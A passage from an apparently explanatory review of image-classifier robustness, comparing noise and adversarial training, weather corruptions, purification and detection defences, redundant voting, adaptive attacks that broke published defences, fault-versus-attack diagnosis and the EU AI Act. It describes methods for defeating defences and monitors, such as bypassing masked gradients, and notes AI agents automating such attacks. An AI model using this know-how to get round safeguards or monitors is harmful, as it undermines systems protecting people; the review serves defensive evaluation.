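|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | About 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks. In training, both the noise and the PGD attack could change each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise in the last two columns is uniform, so every change up to the radius is equally likely. A radius of 0.12 allows changes of up to about 31 steps. Zhang and colleagues measured survival by applying 100 random changes to each picture that a model had labelled correctly and recording how often the label stayed correct.

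Noise training raised survival under noise but left the network defenceless against attacks. The half-space formula helps to explain this. If the boundary is nearly flat, errors under noise become rare while the nearest error is still very close, so noise training soon has little left to correct. For the equal-weight linear classifier with 3,072 values, if uniform noise of radius 0.03 causes errors 1% of the time, an attacker has to change each value by only a fifth of a brightness step, when eight steps are allowed.

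Training on the tail average of the loss, Robey and colleagues' method, seemed to do better at first. It takes 20 random changes per picture and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The resulting network classified 33% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack but none under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the PGD search had evidently missed errors it could have found.

### Whether noise robustness comes "for free"

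Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also makes models robust to noise. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at noise, but acknowledge that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

Their survival scores support this conclusion partly because they cover only pictures that each model labelled correctly before the noise was added. This leaves out 16% of the pictures for the adversarially trained network and 5% for the ordinary one. But a driver needs the car to recognise a stop sign in a noisy picture, so a miss matters even if the model would also have missed the sign without the noise.

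Zhang and colleagues exclude these pictures because giving the same wrong answer every time is not a useful kind of robustness. That is a good reason not to count them as successes. But one of the papers they cite in support would give such a picture a robustness of zero, which means counting it as a failure. Multiplying clean accuracy by survival does this, since it gives the share of all cases in which the model is right both before and after the noise. Zhang and colleagues do not report these products, but one can calculate them from their figures:

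| Training | Right before and after noise of radius 0.03 | Right before and after noise of radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The products slightly understate accuracy in noise, because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

In weak noise, the adversarially trained network is nine points less accurate than the ordinary one, so it is the worse choice for an engineer who expects only weak noise and no attackers. In strong uniform noise, it is 35 points more accurate than the ordinary network, but a network trained on Gaussian noise does equally well there and much better in weak noise. When the strongest test noise is Gaussian instead, the adversarially trained network reaches 76.7% accuracy and the Gaussian-trained one 65.8%.

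The result in weak noise is similar under a stricter test, which counts a picture only if the model labels it correctly and keeps that label under at least 99 of 100 random changes of radius 0.03. The ordinary network passes on 85.2% of pictures, the network trained on uniform noise on 89.4%, and the adversarially trained network on 82.2%.

Larger networks weaken the case for adversarial training as protection against noise. Zhang and colleagues also tested five vision transformers, a newer type of network, which had been trained on other pictures before CIFAR-10. At radius 0.12, the product for the largest, ViT-L, is 86.7% after ordinary training, 89.1% after uniform-noise training and 85.6% after adversarial training. Uniform-noise training beat adversarial training on four of the five transformers. But ViT-L still needed adversarial training to withstand a capable attacker. Under AutoAttack,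 it was right on 43% of pictures after adversarial training and on none after ordinary or uniform-noise training.

Adversarial training also takes more computing time than ordinary or noise training. One pass through the training images took 950 seconds instead of 82 for ViT-L, and 30 seconds instead of 3 for ResNet-18.

Some of the robustness a network gains in training doesn't carry over to new pictures. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 withstood a 20-step PGD attack on 74% of its training pictures but only 49% of test pictures. Noise training can have the same problem. Ford and colleagues trained a network on strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.15) until it classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly, but it managed only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

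### Fog, contrast and fine detail

Uniform and Gaussian noise are convenient to simulate, but a road camera also has to cope with weather. In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested three versions of a network on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the ImageNet-C corruption test with smaller pictures:

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
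| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Blur from frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Strongest fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Strongest loss of contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Both kinds of special training improved average performance, but an engineer who chose a model by that average would get a much worse one for dense fog.

Protection against noise can depend on details that people barely notice, such as JPEG compression. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, and it correctly classified 57% of pictures with the strongest noise in the test. Accuracy fell to 10% on the published copies of the same noisy pictures, which are stored as JPEG files. Many cameras compress their pictures, so a test that adds noise after compression could greatly overestimate accuracy in practice.

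Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for an explanation in spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail. Random noise contains far more high frequencies than natural pictures do, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low ones.

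To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 pictures, always at the same strength, and measured the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made the network much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. When they restricted random noise to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. Both kinds of training seem to make a network rely less on fine detail, which noise disrupts, and more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog changes.

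Relying less on fine detail may also explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues found that a network could classify more than half of ImageNet's pictures correctly from high-frequency detail that people can hardly see.

Frequency does not explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise made to have the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. The researchers suspect that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in natural pictures.

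More varied training worked better. AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that a program selected to raise accuracy on clean images, gave an average accuracy of 86% on the corruption test and 95% in fog. Yin and colleagues had removed the transformations that change brightness and contrast, so training did not include those parts of the test. In another experiment, they trained on all the corruptions except the one they tested. Accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on frosted-glass blur, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% in fog.

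The choice of score can change whether adversarial training appears to help. In tests by Yin and colleagues, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 77% to 81%, but the mean Corruption Error, measured here relative to the ordinary network, worsened from 100 to 108. Because that score averages ratios, new errors add heavily to it where the ordinary network made few. With changed brightness, for example, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, which is 2.6 times as high.

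These networks are old and small, and the results may also depend on the perturbation budget used in training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training with a well-chosen budget is a strong baseline against corruptions, and that training with noise can overfit to the size of the noise. A budget chosen to withstand attackers may therefore work poorly against weather corruptions.

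### Searching for the worst weather

Adversarial training does not have to use small pixel changes. The same minimum over a maximum can apply to weather, as long as the program has a way to generate it. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, used a network G that adds realistic snow or rain to a clean picture of a traffic sign. A list of numbers z controls how the weather looks. Training then becomes

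minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [max over z in Z of L(G(x, z), y; θ)],

where Z limits how severe the weather may be. They compared three ways to choose z: a single random draw, the most harmful of ten random draws, and a ten-step gradient search. These were the results in the heaviest rain, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, on clean pictures | 57.9% |
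| Adversarial, with small pixel changes | 54.0% |
| Random rain | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten random draws of rain | 59.5% |
| Gradient search for the worst rain | 62.8% |

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations made the model slightly worse in rain, while the same kind of search through simulated rain gave the best result in the table. The choice of perturbations to search therefore matters as much as the use of a search.

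In the heaviest snow, all three methods scored about 76%, so the gradient search did no better than a random draw despite needing much more computing. In the rain test, the severity of the training weather mattered more. Training on only fairly light rain prepared the model for the heaviest rain better than training on the heaviest rain itself, raising accuracy there to 66.1% with random draws and 70.2% with the search.

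*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) also found that searching for harmful corruptions helps. Its method generates corrupted pictures by altering the parameters of an image-processing network, and random alterations were not enough to train the most robust models. A search can help even when there is no attacker, because it finds harmful conditions that random draws rarely produce. But a model that withstands the worst simulated rain may still fail when someone alters individual pixels.

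### Why the nearest error is a poor guide to chance errors

Adversarial training tries to increase the distance from each picture to the nearest error. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue against using that distance as a general measure of robustness. They ask instead how likely a realistic disturbance is to change each individual prediction.

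Suppose a program forecasts good visibility at an airport only if two readings are both above their thresholds, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed measurement error. On Monday, one reading is one standard deviation above its threshold and the other is far above. On Tuesday, both are one standard deviation above. The nearest input with a different forecast is equally far away on both days, but measurement errors would change Monday's forecast 16% of the time and Tuesday's 29% of the time, because on Tuesday either reading could fall below its threshold.

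The distance also doesn't account for how likely each disturbance is. If the nearest error requires a wrong temperature reading and the thermometer is very accurate, a more distant error that requires a wrong humidity reading may be more dangerous. The distance ranks predictions correctly only in special cases, such as a flat boundary with the same uncertainty around every input.

Scher and Trügler tested their argument on a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will fall below 10 kilometres. They calculated the uncertainty of each input from the ten alternative estimates that the weather data included for each hour. For many forecasts, realistic errors in the data almost never changed the result, and no forecast was more likely than not to change. The researchers could not have learned this from the distance to the nearest error. On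 two simpler datasets, ranking predictions by that distance also gave a partly different order from ranking them by how likely realistic errors were to change them.

Like the ImageNet-P score, their measure does not depend on the correct answer. This suits one of their examples, an insurer that wants to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would not have changed the decision. It would not suit a road-sign camera, which has to identify the sign correctly.

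Scher and Trügler's method draws random disturbances and counts how many change the prediction. It can estimate the probability of a change without exploring the input's whole neighbourhood. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, whether the input has ten values or 3,072. Scher and Trügler expect the method to fail for inputs with many values because the neighbourhood is too large to explore fully, but the harder problems are describing realistic disturbances for so many values and measuring very rare errors.

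### Methods that aim at both

Two methods in *PRBench* come closer to protecting against noise and attacks together. AT-PR runs several PGD searches on each picture and trains on the error with the largest region of other errors around it, since random noise is more likely to land in a large region. KL-PGD searches for the change that moves the model's output probabilities furthest from those for the clean picture. The last two columns again multiply clean accuracy by survival:

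| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Right before and after noise of radius 0.03 | Right before and after noise of radius 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 160 |

Both methods lose about two points under attack and gain about three under noise. KL-PGD does this without extra training time, although it was included in the benchmark mainly to study what effect each part of adversarial training has.

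*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proposes another method and retests AT-PR alongside it. With the paper's settings, AT-PR had lower clean accuracy than PGD training on the same network and dataset (80.3% against 82.0%) and practically the same robustness to noise. Its advantage in the earlier benchmark may therefore depend on the details of training.

Their own method starts from a random picture and changes it in many small steps. Each step adds some noise, then moves the picture closer to the clean one and towards a higher loss. The result is a random sample of harmful pictures instead of the single worst one. The training program then gives each picture a weight proportional to

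exp(−β · loss),

so that the most extreme pictures count for less.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised survival in the strongest noise from 77.0% with PGD training to 80.6%, with almost the same clean accuracy. But accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. A developer who expects attackers would lose 13 points of accuracy under attack to gain less than four points of survival in the strongest noise.

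Most of the gain under noise on this network seems to come from the random sampling, since survival was already 79.8% without the weights. The weights hardly differ at β = 0.001, the paper's example value, where a picture with a loss of 10 still has 99% of the weight of one with no loss. Adding the weights raised survival from 64.0% to 67.1% on a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, but made no difference on ResNet-18 with the same pictures.

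Some recent work on models that connect images with text still addresses adversarial perturbations and corruptions separately. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adapts adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder, using detailed captions instead of short category names to guide the training. *Mint* (2025) adapts such models to corrupted images during use, without labels, and leaves adversarial perturbations to future work. A developer who needs protection against both corruptions such as fog and adversarial attacks would have to test each method against the kind of change it was not designed for.

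## Run-time defences and tests for each kind

Training can make errors rarer but not eliminate them, so engineers add defences that act while the system is in use. A program may clean up each picture before the model receives it, compare the model's answer with another sensor's reading, or hand control to a person. Many of these defences work only if a harmful input looks unusual or affects one device at a time. An attacker who knows this can choose a perturbation that looks ordinary or affects every device.

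### Filtering and denoising

Engineers design a filter to remove a kind of damage they expect. A median filter, for example, repairs dead pixels by replacing each pixel value with the middle value of the 3-by-3 block around it. If a dead pixel reads 0 and its eight neighbours read between 118 and 125, the new value will also be in that range, because the fault leaves the neighbours intact. If an attacker raises all nine values by 4, the filter does not remove the change, because the middle value also rises by 4.

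Ferreira and colleagues describe other filters for fog, raindrops and poor light, and programs that fill in missing parts of a picture. Each suits one kind of damage, so the system must first identify which kind a picture has.

Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to the picture, then uses a generative network to remove the noise in many small steps. The noise should drown out an attacker's small change, and the network should return a natural-looking picture. But the network is also a trained model that an attacker can manipulate. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, prove that an attack that follows the gradient through the whole process steers the purifier towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and more often weaken or redirect the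 perturbation.

Purification can also cause errors. Its output varies so much from run to run, according to *Keep It Real* (2025), that a classifier may mislabel a picture it would otherwise get right.

### Fault diagnosis and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Fault diagnosis compares a sensor's reading y with a prediction ŷ based on other information, such as a machine's power use. The system raises an alarm when the size of the residual, r = y − ŷ, exceeds a threshold τ.

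Suppose the residual of a healthy thermometer is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the alarm threshold τ is 3 °C. About one healthy reading in 370 causes a false alarm. A fault that adds 6 °C sets off the alarm on 99.9% of readings, but an attacker who adds 1 °C sets it off on only 2.3%. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machinery, calls an attack stealthy if it shifts the residual by no more than the threshold. It also describes replay attacks, in which someone records normal readings and sends them again later. These readings fit the machine's physics even if the machine is overheating.

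Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems*, also find that standard fault-detection schemes have limited ability to detect attacks. They propose that the machine and its controller exchange combinations of residuals instead of the usual signals, which makes both faults and attacks easier to handle.

Camera images are much harder to predict than temperatures, so monitors for cameras often look for images that differ from the training data. Some use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct images like those in its training set. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unusual.

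A model can handle an unusual picture correctly, and it also makes errors on ordinary pictures, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects the model's actual errors. They also mention an earlier comparison in which several detectors performed worse than their original papers had suggested.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Researchers often report how many bad inputs a detector catches when it accepts 95% of good ones. At that setting, a detector checking 30 good camera images a second would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms every second.

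Other monitors check whether successive answers are consistent. For example, a pedestrian should not vanish in one frame and return in the next. This check can catch errors caused by noise that changes from frame to frame, but not those caused by a sticker that makes the model give the same wrong answer every time.

### What three devices gain over one

Redundancy means using several devices or models for the same job. Suppose three devices each fail with probability 0.01, independently, and the system takes a majority vote. In the worst case, devices that fail give the same wrong answer, so the vote is wrong whenever at least two of them fail. The probability is

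3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.0003, which makes the system wrong about 34 times less often than a single device.

As with the three cameras in the same fog, the gain shrinks if the devices share a cause of failure. Suppose each still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from events that disable all three at once, such as a power cut. The vote then fails with probability 0.0012, four times as often as independence would suggest. A chosen input can remove the gain completely:

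| Situation | Each device is wrong | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1% | 0.03% |
| A tenth of the faults shared by all three | 1% | 0.12% |
| An attack that misleads each model independently 60% of the time | 60% | 65% |
| A chosen input that misleads all three models | 100% | 100% |

When each model is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes the system less reliable than a single model. If an attacker finds an input that misleads all three models, the figure of 0.0003 no longer applies, because the attacker can present that input every time.

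*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the reliability gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. In the example with a shared power supply, voting raises reliability from 99% to 99.88%, compared with 99.97% for independent devices, so it delivers 90% of the expected gain. That percentage sounds good even though the system fails four times as often as its designers expected.

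No voting rule can correct an error that every model makes. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show that the share of objects a voting system gets right must lie between the share that all its detectors get right and the share that at least one gets right. For example, if 90 of 100 stop signs are recognised by all three detectors and 98 are recognised by at least one, the combined system will recognise between 90 and 98.

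### Evidence on shared errors

Much of the recent evidence on shared errors comes from language models answering ordinary questions, with no attacker involved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing three mediocre models with three better ones may therefore make the remaining errors more alike.

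These shared errors can make a vote less accurate than its best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting does not identify which one. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

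Running the same model several times removes only some of its error. When models estimated unknown quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the random part of a model's error was almost uncorrelated between runs, so averaging reduces it. But different models tended to miss the same items in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 by outlier-resistant measures, and averaging does not remove that shared error.

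Redundancy can help even when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 versions of a program. A single version had 387 failures on average, and a majority vote of three versions had 131.

An attack on one model does not always work on others. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies images that make safety filters reject harmless content. The images worked on the intended filter 76% to 86% of the time but on other filters less than 4% of the time. However, the imagined attacker was a company that wanted to disrupt a competitor's filter without affecting its own, so the images did not need to work on other filters. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) instead examines an attacker who wants the same image to mislead several leading models.

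Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three networks that read road signs. For each label j, the system adds up the probabilities from the networks,

w₁g₁ⱼ + w₂g₂ⱼ + w₃g₃ⱼ,

where gᵢⱼ is the probability that network i gives to label j and wᵢ is the network's weight. The label with the highest total wins. Networks with less dangerous errors get more weight, since reading a limit of 20 as 70 is worse than mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing. The combination withstood two standard gradient attacks better than single networks did. But the weighted sum is itself a model with a gradient, so an attacker who knows the networks and weights can attack all three together. A test of security has to include that attack.

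Different kinds of sensors are less likely to share an error than three similar networks that receive the same picture. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera model's output with distance measurements from a laser scanner. A printed sticker may mislead the camera model without changing the shape that the scanner measures. The comparison helps confirm that an object is there, but simple distance measurements cannot check what a sign says.

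### Access limits and safe fallbacks

Access limits work only against people, by reducing the number of tries they get. If 1% of random changes cause an error, an attacker blocked after ten tries has a 10% chance of finding one, compared with 95% for the earlier attacker with 300 tries. An attacker who can open 30 accounts gets 300 tries again. Kassis and colleagues note that a login system can block a user after repeated failures, but senders of spam or phishing pages can often retry as much as they like. A limit also does nothing against an attacker who searches on a private copy of the model, and it may lock out an honest customer whose phone has a faulty camera.

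If a monitor raises an alarm, the system can stop, ask a person to take over, or switch to a simpler controller that does not use the model. These responses can work whatever the cause, as long as the alarm goes off in time. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple controller is hard to design for a car that depends on learned vision to find the road. Handing control to a driver is dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 139 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need. Emergency braking may be no safer on a motorway.

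An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. Someone who can make a car's monitor raise alarms can stop traffic without making the car misread a sign. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes the same kind of harm, in which a filter drives customers away by rejecting harmless images. Engineers therefore need to test how easily someone can trigger an alarm as well as avoid one.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

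A fixed test set can estimate a failure rate for chance perturbations. Suppose a team collects 10,000 pictures of stop signs at random from foggy approaches on a car's routes, and the system misreads 120. The estimated failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0% to 1.4%. This interval is valid only if the pictures are independent. If the team had instead taken ten pictures on each of 1,000 approaches, and the system had read either all ten or none of them correctly on each approach, the interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.9%. The result applies only to fog like that in the sample.

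If the 10,000 pictures instead come from known attacks, a perfect score shows only that those attacks fail. The next attacker can study the system and use a different attack, so the stored pictures are not a random sample of future attacks. A tester therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

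Test software also goes out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source tools for testing robustness, but only five had received a code change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. They estimate that within about 3.4 years, half of such tools will have gone 180 days without a change. An inactive tool may still run correctly, but it will not include attacks invented since its last update.

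### The record of broken defences

Researchers have repeatedly published defences that passed their own tests and then failed against an adaptive attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting attacked pictures. One was a network with an extra label for such pictures, which flagged 98.5% of attacks aimed at an ordinary network on handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the network with the extra label, it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average. The detector's score on the old attacks did not show how hard it was to find a picture that the model gets wrong and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner also broke the other nine methods, although two of them made attacks harder on simple pictures.

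A year later, Athalye and colleagues showed that many defences only masked the gradient that an attack uses, leaving the model's errors in place. For example, a defence might round each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent stops moving. The attacker can get around this by including the rounding when computing the model's output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. If a defence adds random changes instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

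"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training did not mask gradients, and a network trained this way had 47% accuracy under attack on small colour images.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

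- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the model's internals works better than one with access.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger perturbation budget does not produce more errors.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with an unlimited budget.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, including one that combined several models trained to be diverse. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original tests did not support the claims, not that the thirteen ideas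 are worthless.

### Evaluations since 2025

Diffusion-based purification seemed more promising, partly because its randomness and long computation make it hard to attack. In a 2025 conference paper, Kassis and colleagues found errors in the code that earlier attacks used to calculate gradients. They also criticise purifying each attacked picture only once. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of the purified versions of a picture. The defence will probably succeed in a single trial, but an attacker who submits the picture ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error.

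Accuracy under attack fell below 17.2% with correct gradients and repeated trials. A majority vote over several purified copies helped the defence somewhat. Kassis and colleagues then designed smooth changes that affect many neighbouring pixels at once and are harder for the purifier to remove. These changes brought accuracy close to zero even with the vote.

*TARO* (2026) repeated the attack with smooth changes on two standard purifiers, and accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. The paper's own purifier did much better, but the test used only 64 pictures because the attack needs so much computing. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

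Other recent work shows that a weak attack can easily make a defence look strong. *Keep It Real* describes an attack on a purifier that left accuracy at 69%, about the same as adding random noise. The gradients contained no useful information, so the result was not evidence of robustness. A later attack succeeded after two days on two powerful processors. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains one source of such failures. Some attacks calculate the gradient as if the defence left the picture unchanged. This works well for blurring or JPEG compression, which change little, but diffusion purifiers change even clean pictures a lot, so the calculated gradient is badly wrong.

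*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) includes checks for these problems in its tests of purifiers for AI agents that read web pages. Its attack follows the gradient through the whole defence and averages over the random noise. When the researchers ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and by another 15 points (95% interval 2.5 to 30) for a second. The shorter attack had therefore overstated the second purifier's robustness.

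They also raised the perturbation budget from 8 brightness steps to 128 on ten pages. Accuracy fell to 30% for one purifier and 35% for the other. By Athalye and colleagues' standard, accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows, so the attack may still be missing some errors.

Standard attack suites make results easier to compare. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews the evidence on one such suite, AutoAttack, whose creators used it to retest more than 50 defended models. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of methods for a particular kind of perturbation budget. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack and found that accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. Research from 2025 also found masked gradients in a popular form of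 adversarial training under some settings. Talluri mentions similar problems with language models, where a stronger attack succeeded far more often against a defended model.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence requires its own. AI agents have started to automate some of them. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, the best agent broke 75% of the defences in simplified exercises and 13% of those in researchers' real code. Agents have improved much since then, so 13% is probably too low for current ones.

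*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for models that handle both images and text.

### What a tester can claim

A team that tests with natural perturbations can report a failure rate with a confidence interval, as in the foggy stop-sign example. More data narrows the interval.

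A claim about attacks has to specify the attacker. For example, a team might report that an attacker who knew the model and all its defences, and could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, failed on 480 of 1,000 pictures. The confidence interval for that 48% is about three percentage points either way. It accounts for chance in the choice of pictures, but not for the possibility of a better attack. Testing more pictures would narrow the interval, but a better attack could still succeed on more of them, so 48% is an estimated upper bound on adversarial robustness.

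A mathematical guarantee gives a lower limit. If the model is a smoothed classifier whose certificate covers 35% of the pictures for the same budget, its adversarial robustness on the full set is between 35% and 48%. Neither figure applies to larger changes or measures how often an attack will happen.

### Telling a fault from an attack

Black stripes in a car's camera image may come from a worn sensor or from someone who has broken into the data link. A monitor that detects the stripes does not identify the cause. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in electricity systems with many small sources, such as rooftop solar panels. Some faults there go unnoticed because they occur in weak sunlight, when the current is too low to blow a fuse. Training a classifier to separate faults from attacks is difficult because serious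 incidents are rare.

Companies usually rely on analysts to combine physical measurements with software logs, which is slow. Ahsan and colleagues automate part of this work. Their program starts from the abnormal measurement in the incident report and traces it through the control software, back to where the data could have entered and forward to the commands it affected. It then compares these paths with recorded events, such as network messages, to find likely causes. They tried it on five cases, using one to explore how the method can reach the wrong conclusion.

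Another approach is to place detectors at different points in the system. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts one beside the controller and one beside the machine. The paper proves that faults and attacks produce different combinations of residuals in the two detectors, and simulations support the result.

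A system can also act before an attack is confirmed. The method in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) keeps a running estimate of which sensors are under attack, switches off suspect sensors and probes the system when the evidence is unclear.

Logs can help a team distinguish an attack from a fault, even when faults are far more common. Suppose a company has 200 camera faults for every attack, and three cameras on a car fail within the same second. If such simultaneous failures occur in 1% of fault incidents and 80% of attacks, the odds of a fault fall from 200:1 to 2.5:1, so the probability of an attack is 29%. The team then finds an unexplained login to the car's update server, which it would expect in 2% of fault incidents and 50% of attacks. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known, the probability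 of an attack rises to 91%. An attacker who knows what the team looks for may disable one camera at a time and erase the record of the login, so these percentages are less dependable for attacks than for faults.

Mistaking an attack for a fault can leave the attacker in control. The team replaces the camera, but the stripes return, and restarting the car may have erased the evidence. Ahsan and colleagues warn that this mistake makes recovery ineffective and leaves the system more vulnerable. The opposite mistake wastes time while the fault remains. A company may take a whole fleet off the road and search its network for an intruder when it only needed to replace a cable.

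The right response depends on these costs as well as the probability. If missing an attack costs £500,000 and an unnecessary security response costs £20,000, the response is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 500,000) = 3.8%.

The three simultaneous camera failures are therefore enough to call in the security team, even though a fault is still the more likely explanation. Meanwhile, the engineers can stop using the cameras, copy the logs before restarting anything, and check whether other cars have the same stripes. These steps make sense whatever the cause.

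## How law and safety standards assign the two kinds

In the European Union, the cause of a model's error can determine which legal duty applies. The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or programs that assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

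### Accidents and attacks in Article 15

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. It mentions redundancy, such as backup plans, as a way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Its list of threats includes adversarial examples and model evasion.

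Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret this as a division by intent, with robustness as protection against unintentional causes and cybersecurity as protection against intentional ones. On this reading, paragraph 4 covers noise and distribution shift, and paragraph 5 covers evasion attacks. Earlier EU documents, including ethics guidelines from 2019 and a Commission white paper from 2020, treated resistance to attacks as part of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act, but Recital 27, in the Act's non-binding introduction, still includes it under "technical robustness".

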